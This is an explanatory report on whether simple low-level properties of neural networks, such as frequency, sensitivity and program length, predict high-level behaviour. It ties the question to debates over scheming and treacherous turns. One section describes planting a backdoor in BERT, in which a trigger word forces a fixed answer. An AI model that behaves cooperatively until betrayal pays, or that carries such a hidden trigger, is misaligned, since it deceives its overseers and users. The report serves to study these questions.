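# Does the simplicity of a neural network's parts carry over to its high-level behaviour?

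## The dispute and the terms it needs

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. A big network can usually fit the same examples with many different functions, which give different outputs on other inputs. Theorists have found that common designs lean towards simple functions, where "simple" has an exact, low-level meaning, for example, that the output changes slowly as the input changes or that the weights are small. Writers on AI safety have used these findings to argue about which goals an advanced system will end up with. Their arguments depend on inferring the simplicity of a whole behaviour, such as deceiving an overseer, from the simplicity of small parts.

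In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that networks favour low-frequency functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. They took this as evidence against a treacherous turn, in which a system suddenly switches from cooperative to hostile behaviour when it judges that it can succeed. An earlier argument used simplicity to reach the opposite conclusion. Joe Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming* discusses the idea that training might favour schemers (systems that behave well in training to gain power or pursue other goals later) because their goals can be simpler.

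In September 2024, AISafety.info, a website that publishes introductions to AI safety, discussed the low-frequency argument in *What are inductive biases*, a post on what learning processes tend to learn. The first version mistakenly said that networks would probably fail to learn a behaviour if it was low-frequency, instead of high-frequency. A commenter pointed out the contradiction and, once it was cleared up, asked what frequency meant here. The commenter called it "quite a low-level concept" and wondered whether it corresponded to simplicity and complexity, or perhaps to underfitting and overfitting (matching the examples too loosely or too closely).

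The reply conceded most of the point. Its writer thought it unclear what frequency corresponds to, and did not see how to "build up high-level concepts from 'low-frequency' building blocks" and then judge whether the result is also low-frequency. Partly for this reason, the writer found Belrose's argument too vague to be very persuasive. But the writer found it "about as hand-wavy" to claim that utility maximization (always choosing the action that scores highest on some fixed measure of value) has a low description length, meaning that it can be specified briefly.

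The two complaints are essentially the same. Frequency and description length both have exact definitions, but nobody in the exchange had a way to compute either of them for "cooperate until betrayal would work". In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* reopened the wider dispute over Belrose and Pope's essay.

### Layers, units and features

The plainest kind of network is a feedforward network, which passes its input through a series of functions called layers. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* writes a network of n layers as

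f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))).

Each layer is a function that takes a list of numbers and outputs another list, which becomes the next layer's input. Feeding one function's output into another is called composition, and the number of layers composed is the network's depth.

Each number in a layer's output is a unit. To compute it, the layer multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum z through a fixed nonlinear function. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Without a nonlinear function, many layers could compute no more than a single layer can, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear.

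The lecture slides by Kang, in *Deep feedforward networks*, contain a network small enough to run by hand. Its task is "exclusive or" (XOR): given two inputs that are each 0 or 1, output 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No linear function can manage this. Raising the first input from 0 to 1 has to raise the output if the second input is 0 and lower it if the second input is 1, whereas a linear function responds in the same way both times. Kang's network has two ReLU units in its first layer and one linear unit in its second:

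h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
output = h₁ − 2h₂

| Inputs | Sum | h₁ | h₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Here h₁ equals the number of ones in the input, and h₂ is 1 only when both inputs are 1. Quantities like these are called features, which are properties of the input that a network computes and represents internally. These two make the remaining work easier, because the correct output is a linear function of h₁ and h₂, though not of x₁ and x₂, so the second layer can be linear.

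### Training and inductive bias

Gradient descent, rather than a person, sets the weights of a practical network. It starts from random weights, measures the error on some examples, and moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to how steeply the error depends on that weight. For example, if the −2 in the XOR network were −1, the input 1, 1 would give 2 − 1 = 1 instead of the correct 0. If the error is the square of the difference, its slope with respect to the faulty weight is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, and the output (holding the other weights fixed) drops from 1 to 0.8. Training repeats such corrections a very large number of times, changing all the weights at once.

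A trained network may look nothing like what a person would have written. *Feedforward Neural Networks* uses the rule "if x then y else z" as an example, where each input is either true or false. A tidy solution has two ReLU units, one for "x and y" and one for "z but not x". In one run, gradient descent also solved the task to within 1% in the worst case, after 10,000 passes through the data. But the weights were numbers like 2.47 and −2.74, and the units had no simple description. Other runs can give quite different weights, according to the chapter.

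Many functions fit any finite set of examples, so something besides the examples must determine which one training produces. The inductive bias of a learning process is its tendency to produce some of these functions rather than others. AISafety.info gives the example of a person who logs their energy level for a few days, joins the points with straight lines, and extends the outermost lines forever. The fit is decent near the data but absurd far from it, because a person's energy goes up and down while the line keeps climbing or falling, and no amount of further data will fix this. The same holds for a network whose hidden layers (those before the last) all use ReLU and whose output layer is linear. It computes a function made of finitely many straight pieces, so along any one direction the function is a straight line after the last bend.

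### Four measures of simplicity

A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that score low on some stated measure of complexity. Four measures matter most in this report. Frequency is how quickly the output goes up and down as the input moves. Sensitivity is how often a small change to the input, such as flipping one bit, changes the output. The weight norm is the overall size of a network's weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) describes how engineers usually keep it down, by shrinking every weight slightly after each update. Program length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that computes the function in a fixed programming language.

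Unlike the other measures, the weight norm is a property of a particular set of weights. The two "if x then y else z" networks compute nearly the same function, but the sum of the squared weights and constants is about 230 for the tidy network and about 153 for the trained one. Scoring the function itself requires taking the smallest norm among all the networks that compute it.

Researchers often use one measure of simplicity as a proxy for another. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, 2025) lists frequency and sensitivity among the approximations of Kolmogorov complexity. Such approximations are useful because no general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but using them assumes that the measures correlate.

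### What "carry over" can mean

To ask whether low-level simplicity carries over to behaviour is to ask several things at once, and they can have different answers.

The worry about building blocks in the AISafety.info exchange is a *bound question*: do the parts' scores limit the score of the whole? We can test this with the XOR network. As the sum of its inputs increases from 0 to 2, its output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so its graph has a single peak. If we double that output, so that it ranges from 0 to 2, and use it as the input sum of a second copy of the network, the second copy's sum goes up to 2 and back down. The second copy's output therefore rises and falls twice. Two copies produce two peaks, three produce four, and ten produce 512 with only 20 ReLU units in total. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) discusses the single-peak shape under its usual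 name, the tent map.

Each copy has a slope of 2 on the way up and −2 on the way down, but the composed function has slopes of ±1,024. The parts still limit how steep the whole can be, but that limit is the product of their slopes, so it doubles with every copy. Program length hardly grows, because a program for the 512-peak function needs only the program for one copy and an instruction to repeat it ten times. So the bound question has different answers for frequency and program length, even in the same network. The draft textbook chapter *Feedforward Deep Networks* makes the general point in its opening lines that each unit performs a relatively simple operation, yet the whole network's function can become arbitrarily complex.

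The commenter who asked whether frequency corresponds to simplicity was raising a *ranking question*, which is whether frequency puts behaviours in the same order as program length would. The function with 512 peaks suggests that it may not, since that function has a high frequency but a short program. John Maxwell gave two more general cases in a comment on evhub's AI Alignment Forum post *Inductive biases stick around* (2019). A tall square wave, which jumps back and forth between two levels, is far from smooth but has a very short description. A random walk, which moves up or down in small random steps, is smooth in Maxwell's sense (no two neighbouring points are far apart) but has a long description, because it must record every step. Maxwell suspected that the supposed link between smoothness and description length was "an unexamined premise".

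Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) have since examined it, at least in part, in *Neural Redshift*. They gave networks random weights, evaluated each one on a grid of input points, and scored the resulting pattern both by its frequencies and by how far a standard compression algorithm could shrink it. The two scores were closely correlated. This does not refute Maxwell, because the correlation holds across functions that random networks compute, and a square wave picked by hand is not drawn from that population. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) takes about the right view, which is that one generally expects smoother functions to be simpler, but smoothness is "clearly a very rough measure" of Kolmogorov complexity. Such a measure can rank most functions correctly and still misplace the particular behaviour in dispute.

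AISafety.info's corrected sentence, that networks will by default fail to learn a high-frequency behaviour, answers a *prediction question*, which is whether the score predicts what training will find. Training can miss a function that scores well. If energy levels follow a regular daily wave, the true function varies slowly and takes one line of code, yet the person with the ruler never finds it outside the logged days. Frequency and program length both rate this function as simple, but neither predicts the failure, because the learning process has a bias that neither measure captures.

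Knowing that a network *could* compute some function does not help much either. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for doing badly on examples held back from training. The resulting networks were almost perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Their weights were close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5% on new data. Ordinary training by gradient descent therefore reached a good solution even though bad ones were nearby. The network's capacity cannot explain this, since the same network could hold either solution.

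Theorems can leave the same gap. For looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, Musat proved that the smallest weight norm able to compute a function rises and falls with the function's program length, in a precise sense. This is a strong result about ranking, but Musat links ordinary training with small weights to a preference for short programs only at global optima, the best possible weights for the training objective. Gradient descent is not guaranteed to reach them.

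## Frequency, or how quickly a function varies

Of the four measures, frequency has the closest connection to gradient descent. For simple networks and evenly spread data, theorists can calculate both how long training takes to fit each part of a function and what function it ends up with. Belrose and Pope rely on this work in their case against treacherous turns, so the strength of their case depends heavily on what "frequency" means there.

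### Splitting a function into waves

A Fourier decomposition writes a function as a sum of waves. For one input x, it has the form

f(x) = a₁ sin(2πk₁x + φ₁) + a₂ sin(2πk₂x + φ₂) + …

Each k is a wave's frequency, the number of full cycles it completes as x increases by 1. Each a is the wave's height, and each φ shifts the wave sideways. A function is low-frequency if its tall waves all have small k. A gentle hill can be built mostly from waves with small k, but a sudden jump also requires waves with large k.

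With many inputs, k becomes a vector with one number per input, and the wave becomes sin(2πk·x + φ), where k·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in k and x. The wave rises and falls along the direction of k and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it. The length of k gives the number of cycles per unit of distance. So a network with thousands of inputs computes a low-frequency function if its input has to move a long way, whichever direction it moves, before the output changes much.

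Nobody can compute this decomposition for a realistic network. A network that takes colour images of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and a grid with only two values per input would contain more than 10⁹²⁴ points. Researchers therefore either study toy problems with one or two inputs or measure a proxy for frequency.

Images also have frequencies, which are easy to confuse with the function's. A zebra's stripes are a high-frequency pattern across the pixels of one picture, whereas a function's frequency is how quickly its output changes as the whole picture changes. For example, a function that adds up the pixels where white stripes would be and subtracts those where black stripes would be responds to a high-frequency pattern, but it varies very smoothly because it is linear in the pixels.

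### Why gradient descent fits slow waves first

The standard explanation assumes a very wide network and very small training steps, so that the weights barely move from their random starting values. All the examples share the same weights, so correcting the error on one example also shifts the outputs on others. Let K be the table of these spillovers, with one entry for each pair of examples. If e is the list of current errors and η is the step size, one training step turns e into

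e − ηKe.

Some patterns of error shrink under this operation without changing shape. These patterns are the eigenvectors of K, which means that Ke equals λe for some number λ, called the eigenvalue. Each step multiplies such an error by 1 − ηλ, so patterns with a large λ disappear quickly.

When the examples are evenly spaced around a circle, the spillover between two of them depends only on how far apart they are, and the patterns are sine and cosine waves. Slow waves have a large λ because neighbouring examples need nearly the same correction, so their spillovers add up. In a fast wave, neighbours need opposite corrections, so the spillovers mostly cancel.

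Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, calculated λ for two-layer ReLU networks and found that it shrinks roughly as 1/k², so the time needed to learn a wave grows as k². If a wave of frequency 1 loses 10% of its error at each step, a wave of frequency 10 loses about 0.1%. After 50 steps, the first has about 0.5% of its error left and the second has 95%. Measured learning times came close to this prediction, growing as k to the power 1.94 in both a shallow network and one with five hidden layers, and 2.11 in one with ten.

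In the same calculation, a network whose units have no added constants cannot represent waves with odd frequencies of 3 or more around the circle. It can fit a wave of frequency 4 but never properly learns the slower wave of frequency 3. Adding the constants fixes this, but the case shows that the network learns slow waves first only for some K. The architecture and the data together determine K, and so the order of learning.

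Later theory has kept to this more careful version. The review *Spectral methods* (2026) describes the explanation as valid for certain situations and some architectures. *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes* (2026) points out that the patterns training acts on separately may not be waves, and proves that the lower frequency is learned first only for pairs of waves that meet stated conditions. Basri and colleagues left open how relevant the case of barely moving weights is to large practical systems, where training also creates new features.

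### Experiments on spectral bias

The tendency to fit slow waves first is called spectral bias, after *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* by Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019). They trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced points from a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network fitted the waves in order from slowest to fastest, even when the fastest was ten times as tall as the slowest and fitting it first would have removed far more of the error.

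Rahaman and colleagues also nudged all the weights of trained networks in random directions. The fast waves faded from the output under smaller nudges than the slow ones did. They concluded that fast waves need finely tuned weights, and that the settings that produce them fill only a small part of the space of possible weights.

A third test used images of handwritten digits. It added a wave to the correct labels as noise, then measured the error against the true labels on images held back from training. Slow noise clearly raised the error. Fast noise hardly affected the lowest error reached, because the network fitted the true labels before it began to fit the noise. If training continued, the error rose again. So the bias can determine which function a network computes, provided that training stops in time, because the network in these experiments learned the fast waves too when given enough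 steps.

### The same function in different coordinates

The second half of the same work contains the most important result for high-level behaviour. Rahaman and colleagues placed the training points on a flower-shaped closed curve in a plane. The network received a point's two coordinates and had to output a signal that depended on the point's position along the curve, a number z from 0 to 1. The signal was again a sum of waves, now with frequencies from 20 to 200 along the curve. The network learned the fast waves more easily when the flower had more petals.

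To see why, consider a flower with 20 petals and the function "distance from the centre". This function varies slowly in the plane, but along the curve it rises and falls once per petal, so it completes 20 cycles as z goes from 0 to 1. In general, a wave's frequency along the curve is its frequency in the plane multiplied by how fast the curve moves in the wave's direction. A circle of radius 1 moves about 6.3 units of distance per unit of z, while the 20-petalled flower moves up to about 63. On the flower's steepest stretches, a wave with about 3 cycles per unit of distance in the plane can therefore have a frequency of 200 along the curve. To reach the same frequency on the circle, the wave would need about 32 cycles per unit of distance.

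So the target function's frequency is 200 or 3 depending on whether it is treated as a function of z or of the plane's coordinates. How difficult the function is for the network depends on which coordinates the network receives.

Engineers use this deliberately. In *Fourier Features Let Networks Learn High Frequency Functions in Low Dimensional Domains*, Tancik, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) trained networks to output the colour at each position in an image. The networks produced blurry pictures when given plain positions, but the same kind of network reproduced fine detail when the researchers first converted each position v into a set of sines and cosines of v. For example, the function sin(2π·50v) has frequency 50 in v, but if one of the inputs is already u = sin(2π·50v), the network can do the same task by copying u, which is a linear function. The conversion needs tuning, because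 the networks overfitted when it included too many high-frequency waves.

This mostly answers the commenter on AISafety.info who asked what frequency corresponds to. For "cooperate until betrayal would work", the input might be text, the numbers into which a model converts its text, or an internal feature that tracks whether betrayal would work. The behaviour could have a high frequency as a function of the text or the numbers, but be a single gentle step as a function of the internal feature.

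### What image classifiers learn

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2022), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, looked for the bias in modern image classifiers using two substitutes for a full Fourier decomposition. One extended the method of adding waves to the labels. Networks learned slow waves almost immediately but did not learn the fastest ones within 250 passes through the data. Wider networks learned fast waves more readily.

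The other method gradually blends one test image into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and measures how quickly the network's output changes along the way. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the output changed more slowly between images of the same class as training went on, and more quickly between images of different classes. The gap between these two rates was wider in more accurate networks, whether the accuracy came from longer training, more data or a better design. On the larger ImageNet collection, the gap also widened with training, though in some designs the output came to change faster within classes too.

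The networks varied smoothly between images with the same label but changed abruptly between images with different labels, and better training increased this contrast. Some fast change is unavoidable, because a good classifier has to change its answer somewhere between a cat and a truck. But the result rules out a simple reading of spectral bias, in which training would smooth the whole function evenly. The blends follow straight lines between pixel values and include images unlike any real photograph, so the measurements partly describe the function on inputs it would never receive in practice.

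The labels also influence what a network learns first. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023, *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*) made artificial images in four classes. One class was easy to tell apart because it contained only patterns from a single band of image frequencies. A standard network learned this class first in all four versions of the data, even when the band was the highest. With real photographs, it quickly learned to recognise zebras, whose images are unusually strong in middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds, whose images are weak at almost every frequency.

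This result concerns the frequencies inside the images, so it does not refute spectral bias. A function can pick out a fine pattern and still vary smoothly as the image changes, as the stripe detector does. But the networks Wang and colleagues studied learned whichever pattern best separated the classes, so the slogan "low frequencies first" is of little use for predicting what a network will pick up in a photograph.

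### Which parts of a network cause the bias

Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks with random weights and found that most of those with ReLU computed low-frequency functions. Part of the bias toward low frequencies therefore comes from the architecture. They then swapped components one at a time to find out which ones were responsible. ReLU and similar activation functions kept the frequency low, as did layer normalization, which rescales a layer's values to a standard average and spread, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Multiplying units together raised the frequency, while changing the width made no difference.

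Replacing ReLU with a sine or with tanh, an S-shaped curve, had the largest effect. In those networks the frequency rose steeply with depth and with larger weights, while in ReLU networks it stayed low at every depth the researchers tried, up to six layers. Composing simple parts can produce a function that varies very quickly, as repeating the tent map does, but random ReLU weights almost never produce one.

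*Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) says nearly the opposite, that ReLU's sharp bend *weakens* spectral bias by letting a network represent functions that aren't smooth. The two claims probably concern different things. A bend adds a long tail of faint, fast waves, which helps the network fit a kink during training. Teney and colleagues measured the average frequency of whole functions, and these waves barely affect that average.

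They also tested whether the bias of the untrained network carries over to the trained one. The task was to add several whole numbers, divide the sum by M, and determine whether the remainder was in the lower half of its range. A smaller M makes the answer alternate faster as the sum grows. ReLU networks solved the task with M = 10, but with M = 7 and M = 4 they could fit the training examples perfectly and still failed on new ones. Some networks with other activation functions (the fixed nonlinear functions inside units) solved all three versions after the researchers tuned them towards higher frequencies.

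In the 2025 study, Teney and three co-authors let an outer training loop design the activation function for each task. For classifying images, the loop found little improvement on ReLU. Elsewhere the gains were often large, and they came with faster-varying functions:

- On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as credit records, ordinary ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap.
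- On pictures that paired a handwritten digit with a photograph, where either would give the right label, ReLU networks relied on the digit alone. They did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. A different activation function shifted them towards the photograph.
- On addition with remainders after division by 27, training converged about ten times faster.

In that study, networks that read handwritten digits did well with ReLU when they had a separate output for each digit. When they had to output the digit as a single number, they did worse, and faster-varying activation functions helped. A person would describe the high-level behaviour of both networks as reading digits, but with a single output the function has to jump between values such as 1 and 7 for images that look rather alike. So the way the output is encoded can change a behaviour's frequency, just as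 the coordinates of the input can.

### Measurements on language models

Direct measurements on language models are scarce, and most use small or old models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) come closest to the experiments above in *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space*. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to judge whether film reviews were positive. They also planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a fixed answer whenever a trigger, such as the meaningless word "cf", appears. They then split the model's output into a part that varies slowly and a part that varies quickly as the numbers encoding the input text change.

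The low-frequency components converged first, as spectral bias predicts. The backdoor was almost purely low-frequency. The high-frequency share of its output was typically about a hundred times smaller than for the honest task, and the model learned the backdoor sooner. However, Wu and colleagues measured the backdoor only on reviews that contained the trigger. These all have the same target output, and a constant function has no high-frequency components. The measurement leaves out the switch from honest to hijacked answers, which happens between reviews without the trigger and reviews with it, so it doesn't show that a hidden conditional behaviour is simpler in frequency than an honest one.

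Other researchers use a different kind of Fourier decomposition, in which they hide some of the words in a prompt and treat the model's output as a function of which words remain. Each component belongs to a set of words, and its degree is the number of words in the set. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" have to be read together, which requires a component of degree 2. *SPEX* (2025) describes these functions as having few large components, mostly of low degree. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds that where a large set of words matters jointly, smaller sets within it usually matter too. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) reports that a small set of interactions dominates the predictions of large models.

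Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, quantify this for GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma, with inputs of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). By their tighter estimate, components of degree 15 or more make up at most about 2% of the total. This is good evidence that these models' outputs seldom depend on many tokens jointly. It is weaker evidence about how abruptly the outputs change, because a component of degree 1 can still flip an answer when one word appears.

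Language models also learn some of their own coordinates, because their first layer, the embedding, turns each token into a list of numbers that training can set freely. Teney and co-authors suggest that this may explain some of the models' flexibility, since the embedding can be arbitrarily complex even if the function that follows it is smooth. Arithmetic may be an example. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) finds that models represent numbers partly as waves, both slow and fast, and use them to add. Whether a number is odd changes at every step along the number line, but it is easy to read from a wave that repeats every two steps.

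### Bounds, rankings and predictions

Rahaman and colleagues show that the height of a fast wave in a ReLU network is limited by the number of straight pieces in the function times its steepest slope. As with the tent map, the limit on the slope multiplies from layer to layer. The number of pieces can also grow exponentially with depth, so slow layers guarantee very little about a deep network. ReLU networks with random weights typically stay far below this limit, but a trained network might not.

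Frequency and program length cannot, in general, rank functions in the same order, because a change of coordinates affects them differently. A program written for the old coordinates works in the new ones once a conversion routine is added, so its length grows by no more than the length of that routine. Frequency, however, can drop from 50 to almost nothing, as it did when the wave became an input. The two measures also differ on the remainder tasks, where the three versions have clearly different frequencies but need almost the same program, with only the value of M changed.

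Frequency also predicts best on those tasks. It gives a reason to expect ReLU networks to solve one version and fail the other two, which program length does not. It also predicts the order of learning well when the inputs are few and evenly spread. In all these cases, the researchers knew the relevant coordinates before training began. For a behaviour like deceiving an overseer, the relevant coordinates are probably features that the network builds during training, and nobody has yet measured the frequency of such a behaviour in those features.

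## Sensitivity to single changes in the input

Sensitivity counts the single changes to an input that alter a function's output. It suits inputs made of separate symbols, such as bits or words, because these can't change gradually and so frequency doesn't apply to them. A one-line program can compute parity, which is whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of ones, yet flipping any bit of any input changes the answer.

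### Counting the flips that matter

Suppose f is a function of n bits, with each bit and the output written as +1 or −1. Its sensitivity at an input x is the number of bits that change f(x) when flipped alone. The average sensitivity over all 2ⁿ inputs is the total influence, I(f). *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) calls this quantity average sensitivity. For example, in a majority vote among three bits, all the bits agree on two of the eight inputs, so no single flip changes the result. On each of the other six, flipping either of the two majority bits changes it. The total influence is therefore (6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

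We can also write any such function as a sum of products of its bits. The majority of three is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Each product is the parity of the bits in it, and its degree is the number of those bits. The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1, so they act as weights. If Wₖ is the total weight of the products of degree k, then

I(f) = 1·W₁ + 2·W₂ + … + n·Wₙ.

The majority of three has weight ¾ at degree 1 and ¼ at degree 3, so its total influence is again 1.5. The formula works because a product of k bits changes sign when any one of its k bits flips, so total influence equals the function's average degree. Because of this link, Hahn and Rofin describe a bias towards low sensitivity as the sequence counterpart of spectral bias.

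The two measures still differ. A wave over a continuous input can complete any number of cycles along one coordinate. A bit has only two values, so degree counts how many bits act together, regardless of how abruptly each one acts. A function that outputs 1 for odd whole numbers and 0 for even ones has a high frequency along the number line. If the input is written in binary, the same function outputs the last bit, so its total influence is 1. Sensitivity, like frequency, therefore depends on the choice of coordinates.

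Sensitivity also ranks functions differently from program length. Parity has the highest possible total influence but a very short program. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, acknowledge such cases but state that functions with low sensitivity have low Kolmogorov complexity. That claim is safest when sensitivity is low at every input, because a function can have low average sensitivity and still be complex. Suppose a function of 40 bits outputs −1 except on a random 1% of inputs. Its total influence is about 40 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.8, less than that of copying a single bit. But listing the exceptions takes roughly 89 billion bits, and most such functions have no shorter description. A rare switch in behaviour would likewise barely change the average.

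### What composition does to it

Suppose an outer function F takes k bits, and each of these is the output of a copy of an inner function g that reads its own separate block of bits. Flipping one bit in block j changes the final output only if it changes g's output on that block and F's output depends on its j-th input at the time. Block j determines whether g's output changes, and the other blocks determine whether F responds. If all the original bits are independent and uniformly random, these two events are independent, so their probabilities multiply. If g is also balanced, meaning that it outputs +1 and −1 equally often, F receives uniformly random inputs, as the definition of I(F) requires. Adding up the probabilities over all the bits gives

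I(F composed with g) = I(F) × I(g).

*A Lower Bound on the Constant in the Fourier Min-Entropy/Influence Conjecture* (2022) takes this rule from work by O'Donnell and Tan, who also showed that nesting a balanced function inside itself keeps it balanced. We can therefore apply the rule at each level of nesting.

Take 81 bits in groups of three. Each group votes, the 27 winners vote in groups of three, and so on through four levels until one bit remains. The total influence is 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. Changing only the operation in each group gives very different results:

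| Operation on three bits | Total influence of one copy | After four levels, on 81 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 1.5 | about 5.1 |
| Parity | 3 | 81 |

Four layers of small votes are less sensitive than a single vote among all 81 bits, which has a total influence of about 7.2. In the single vote, one flip can change the result only when the vote is 41 to 40. This happens on about 18% of inputs, and for each of them, flipping any of the 41 bits in the majority would change the result.

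Nesting balanced operations multiplies their total influences. A balanced function has no constant term, so all its weight lies at degree 1 or above and its total influence is at least 1. The total influence equals 1 only if the function copies or negates a single bit. Nesting any balanced operation that depends on more than one input therefore makes total influence grow exponentially with depth. The number of input bits also grows, so the chance that flipping a random bit changes the output can still fall. For majority of three, this chance falls from 1/2 at one level to 1/16 at four, while for parity it stays at 1.

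The rule can fail when its conditions are not met. *Improved Lower Bounds for the Fourier Entropy/Influence Conjecture via Lexicographic Functions* (2017) gives the total influence of an AND of n bits as 2n/2ⁿ, which is 1 for two bits and 0.5 for four. Composing two-bit ANDs into a four-bit AND therefore halves the total influence, because AND is not balanced. Shared inputs can also break the rule. The parity of "a XOR b" and "b XOR c" is "a XOR c", which has a total influence of 2, where the rule would give 4. Units in the same layer of a network usually share inputs and need not be balanced, so although the rule shows what composition can do, it does not give the sensitivity of a trained network.

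### What transformers tend to learn

Most current language models are transformers. Their layers use attention, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from other positions. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a memory.

The researchers began with random weights and strings of 20 bits. If every function were equally likely, flipping a random bit would change the output about half the time. When the weights were drawn uniformly from a wide range, transformers mostly computed functions far less sensitive than that, and less sensitive than the LSTMs' functions. With the starting weights engineers normally use, both designs had low sensitivity, though the transformers' was still lower. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels.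 Sensitivity rose in both during training, but the transformers' functions were less sensitive once both designs had fitted every label.

Transformers and LSTMs differed most clearly on parity. With 30,000 training examples, transformers failed to learn the parity of all 40 bits, while LSTMs learned it easily. When the parity depended on only four of the 40 bits, transformers found the right function even with 5–20% of the training labels wrong, whereas LSTMs memorized the examples and did little better than chance on new ones.

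Bhattamishra and colleagues say that the low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the success on four bits, even though the total influence is 4 in that task and 40 in the other. They also failed to get good results from transformers when five out of 100 bits counted. A random flip changes the answer less often in that task (5% of the time) than in the four-bit task (10%), so judging by sensitivity relative to length, it should be easier. Finding the relevant bits is a search problem, and there are about 75 million ways to choose five bits out of 100, compared with about 91,000 ways to choose four out of 40.

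The bias can also lead to wrong answers. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies noise in the input bits rather than in the labels. With noisy inputs, the function that predicts the labels best can be less sensitive than the true function. The paper reports that transformers still recovered some parities and majorities of a few bits, but typically failed on random functions of a few bits, especially when the best predictor was less sensitive than the true function.

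For images and text, a flip needs a substitute. Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, add random noise to one patch of an image, or to the numbers that encode one token, and record how often the prediction changes. On CIFAR-10, they compared networks with similar training accuracy:

| Network | Sensitivity |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 0.3673 |
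| ConvMixer (convolutional, reads patches) | 0.0829 |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 0.0827 |
| ViT-small (transformer) | 0.0050 |
| ViT-simple (transformer) | 0.0014 |

ConvMixer reads images in patches, as transformers do, but does not use attention. It did not score as low as the transformers, so patches alone do not produce the low score. The gap was much smaller between two large networks pretrained on ImageNet, where the transformer scored 0.0191 and the convolutional network scored 0.0342. In tests on whether two sentences or questions have the same meaning, the transformer RoBERTa scored 0.002 and 0.03, while LSTMs scored 0.15 and 0.09. But Bhattamishra and colleagues found no consistent difference between transformers and LSTMs on film reviews, so transformers do not seem to score lower on every language task.

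Vasudeva and colleagues also tested whether transformers are biased toward low sensitivity or toward relying on few tokens. They built artificial data in which a model could predict the label from either a few decisive tokens or a larger number of weaker ones. A one-layer attention model relied on whichever set gave the less sensitive function, even when that was the larger set. This is good evidence of a bias toward low sensitivity itself, though the model was very small.

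### Why sensitive functions are hard to reach

Transformers can represent parity but fail to learn it, which Hahn and Rofin attribute to how attention averages. In a string of n bits, one bit typically contributes about 1/n of an average over all positions, so its influence fades as the string gets longer. Layer normalization can restore that influence, because it divides a layer's values by their spread. If flipping one bit makes a difference of 0.001 and the spread is also 0.001, the difference after division is 1. But if a small change to the weights raises the spread to 0.011, the same difference shrinks to about 0.09, so the network computes parity only while its weights stay almost exactly right.

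Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about sharpness, which is how much the output changes when the weights move slightly in a random direction. Consider a transformer that computes f with outputs of ±1 and is wide enough for its depth. For any fixed size of weight change, however small, the average squared change in the output is at least about I(f)/n once the inputs are long enough. For parity, this bound is 1, which is the same error as a network that always outputs 0. Solutions for parity are therefore sharp minima, tiny low-error regions surrounded by weights with high error. For majority, I(f) grows only as the square root of n, so the bound falls towards zero.

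Their experiments agreed with the theorem. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, while for majority and the first bit it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also generated random functions of 10 bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. Over all 1,024 inputs, the functions the transformers learned were less sensitive than the real ones and had flatter minima. The theorem covers only very long inputs, and it describes the error landscape without proving which path training takes through it.

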